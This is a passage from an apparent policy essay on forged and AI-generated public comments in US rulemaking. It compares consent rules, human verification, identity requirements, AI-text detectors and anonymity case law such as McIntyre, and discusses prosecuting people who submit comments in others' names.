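New York Attorney General Letitia James addressed stolen names more directly. Her 2021 report on the net neutrality comments recommended that advocacy groups get valid consent before sending a message in anyone's name. She urged agencies and legislatures to hold these groups and their vendors more accountable for what they submit, and to add technical safeguards against automated bulk submissions. She also asked lawmakers to strengthen laws against deceptive and unauthorised comments.

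For the tyre-pressure repeal, an agency could require anyone who files comments for other people to identify themselves and their client, and to record when each person agreed and what text they saw. The agency could then contact a random sample of the named commenters. If 10% of the platform's letters were unauthorised, replies from 30 people in the sample would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one. This is much easier than finding a rare significant comment, because the agency needs only enough evidence to justify investigating the whole batch.

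The difficulty is getting replies. The air district in Southern California wrote to 172 people and heard back from five. At that rate, an agency would have to contact about 1,000 people to get 30 replies, and those who replied might not be typical. The organiser would have a reason to help if a rule required them to supply working contact details and let the agency set aside the names on a batch that failed the check.

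The same rule would burden honest groups. A union collecting letters from its drivers would have to keep records of who had agreed, and some drivers might not want their employers to discover those records. Keeping records would be harder for a small group than for a company like CiviClick, which already has a database. Agencies could limit the duty to organisers that file more than, say, 1,000 comments.

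A dishonest company could also avoid the duty by filing each letter through the ordinary form as if an individual had sent it. A consent rule works best against campaigns that operate openly, including those whose clients don't know that a vendor is inventing signatures. The broadband companies may not have known about the fraud in 2017, but not knowing would itself have breached a duty to check consent.

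### California's definition of a person

California took a different approach with SB 1159, a state senate bill by Christopher Cabaldon. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that the bill would exclude AI systems from terms such as "person" and "interested person" in state laws including those on public records, open meetings and administrative procedure. The final version passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). It went to the governor on 28 August and would become law unless vetoed by 30 September.

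Planning Magazine described the bill as letting public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, but the bill's definition appears narrower. It would stop an AI agent from claiming a right to comment on its own behalf. The consultant who runs the platform and the mechanic are both people, so the bill would make little difference to any of the three submissions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) acknowledges that generative AI has helped people take part by drafting their comments, and an agency that read the bill as permission to discard machine-written text would discard people's comments too.

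### Which rule catches which comment

The South Coast air district in Southern California is considering human verification for all submissions, according to Planning Magazine. The table compares that step with the other proposals and includes proof of identity, which neither H.R. 9643 nor ACUS would require.

| Rule | Copied letters, stolen names | Platform's varied letters | Mechanic's comment |
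|---|---|---|---|
| Human check at submission | Slows bots, but not paid workers | Slows bots, and may block lawful bulk uploads | Passes, unless software files it for her |
| Label for mass comments | Labels the text but leaves the stolen names | Probably misses them | No effect |
| Flag for computer-generated text | Misses a letter that a person wrote | Flags some, with or without consent | May flag her |
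| Removal on complaint | Helps victims who find their names | Helps victims who find their names | No effect |
| Proof of consent from organisers | Works if the company files openly | Separates supporters from forgeries | No effect |
| Proof of identity | Stops most of them | Stops most forgeries | Stops her if she lacks accepted documents or fears being named |
| AI systems are not "persons" | No effect | No effect | No effect |

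The human check costs the agency little, and Regulations.gov already has one. It would probably have stopped Weiss's bot, but it does little against a well-funded campaign. If each test took a worker ten seconds, passing the tests for Broadband for America's 8.5 million fake comments would have taken about 23,600 hours. At $5 an hour, that is $118,000, less than 3% of what the group spent. AI agents have also become much better at passing such tests.

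A strict check could also block legitimate commenters. ACUS notes that Regulations.gov has a channel for software to submit comments in bulk, which lets agencies know which organisation sent them. An agency that required a human to make every submission might have to close that channel, even though it makes campaigns easier to trace. A blind commenter who relies on an AI agent to complete web forms might fail the check even if she had approved every word.

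Removal on complaint takes little effort and harms almost nobody, but it depends on victims searching a docket they may never have heard of. An agency would also have to verify the complaint, since an opponent of the drivers' union could claim that a driver's real letter was forged. Anonymising the letter limits the damage from a false complaint, because the argument stays in the docket.

### The right to comment without a name

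A general identity requirement would stop more forgeries than any other rule in the table, but it would also have the most serious drawbacks. Section 553 opens rulemaking to "interested persons" without requiring them to identify themselves, and Regulations.gov accepts anonymous comments. An agency could ask commenters to sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, which can check identity documents. That would turn away some people without the right documents. It could also exclude foreign manufacturers and deter a coach company employee who wants to report that her employer disables the alarms.

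The Constitution also protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a $100 fine against Margaret McIntyre by seven votes to two. She had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio law required a name and address on campaign literature. Ohio argued that it needed the law to prevent fraud, but the Court pointed out that the state already had specific laws against false campaign statements.

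A comment form differs from a leaflet because an agency that refuses anonymous comments does not stop anyone from publishing their views elsewhere. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require officials to listen. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court held that a state may generally disclose the names on a referendum petition, partly because disclosure helps expose forged signatures. But a petition signature counts towards putting a law to a vote, so the state must know that the signer is a real and eligible voter. A comment has no such legal effect, so the case for checking commenters' names is weaker.

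The Constitution allows more regulation of organisers. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists disclose who funded their efforts to influence Congress, including through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". A rule that made the consultant disclose its client would be much closer to that law than to the one Ohio used against McIntyre.

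Identity matters for some comments. Mendelson points out that an agency writing a rule on disabled access should care whether a comment comes from a wheelchair user. Identity also matters when a commenter claims a career in social work, as one of Weiss's invented commenters did. An agency could invite such people to prove their experience in confidence and then publish their comments without names. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor quoted in Planning Magazine, has similarly suggested granting anonymity once an official has validated the person.

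He would also ask commenters for a postcode or pose a question that shows their stake in the issue. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the same article, prefers small checks like a postcode because people who fear a data leak may not comment. Such checks are easy to add, but a forger who has bought a marketing list will have the postcodes too.

### Labels, detectors and people who need help

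A rule could ask commenters to declare that they used AI. The mechanic would probably do so, but the marketing company would not. If agencies then gave less weight to declared comments, the rule would penalise honest commenters, much as voluntary disclosure penalises honest agencies. Organisers could declare their use of AI more safely if agencies used the declaration only to sort letters.

ACUS's alternative, in which the agency does the flagging, depends on distinguishing machine-written comments from human ones. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 of the 20,000 comments in a docket. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 900 machine-written comments and 380 human ones, so about 30% of the flagged comments would be written by people. That share would be higher on a docket with a smaller proportion of machine-written comments. H.R. 9643 sensibly leaves the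 question of detection to a GAO study, although it still makes agencies set a policy first.

A reliable detector would also create a fairness problem. Well-funded companies already hire lawyers to draft their comments, and agencies treat those comments as the companies' own views. Mendelson made this point to defend individuals who use a campaign group's wording, but it also applies to the mechanic, who gets from a model some of the help that a coach company gets from its law firm. If the agency discounts her comment because she did not write it herself, it should discount the company's comment too.

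Campaigners also worry about losing this access. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, one of the loudest critics of the California campaigns, told Planning Magazine that AI comments will make all comments less credible and that the safeguards against them will discourage people from taking part. Hickler notes that online commenting brought in carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. These people are also the most likely to give up when faced with an extra login or a failed CAPTCHA.

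### Punishing the forger and answering the comment

An authority can punish someone for using another person's name without deciding who or what wrote the comment. Federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the government. Aggravated identity theft may add two years if the offender used a real person's identity, but it probably doesn't cover invented names like those the college student used at the FCC. State law can also apply to forged names, as New York's settlements with the marketing companies showed.

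Prosecutors face two difficulties. One is that the false statement must be "material", meaning that it could have influenced the decision. A defendant accused of forging 10,000 bare statements of support could argue that the names made no difference because comments are not votes. The government could reply that agencies do notice public resistance, as Mendelson argues, but it would then have to admit in court that the number of comments matters. Congress could remove the doubt by making it an offence to submit a comment in a real person's name without permission. Such a law would not affect the kind of anonymity at issue in McIntyre, because the signature "Concerned Parents" does not use a real person's name.

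Forgers are also hard to find. Nobody has identified who sent the comments on ATF's proposal or some of the fake comments to the FCC. Better records of bulk submissions would help more than heavier penalties. Such records would also have helped the South Coast district establish how many of the emails it received were genuine.

Discounting a comment because a machine wrote it raises a different legal problem. The agency must answer significant comments, and a false name does not invalidate an argument. ACUS allows for this by recommending that an agency that relies on a falsely attributed comment keep an anonymised version. If one of the marketing company's letters contained a sound objection, the agency should remove the stolen name, refer the company to prosecutors and answer the objection.

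Suppose instead that the agency's policy sends all computer-generated comments to a separate folder, and staff read only a summary of it. The mechanic's calculation goes into that folder with the platform's letters, and the final preamble still puts the cost at $40 million a year. A coach drivers' union that sued over the repeal could rely on her comment even though the union had not written it. The agency would have to explain why it ignored evidence that its main figure was four times too high, and it could not do so by pointing to the comment's "computer-generated" label.
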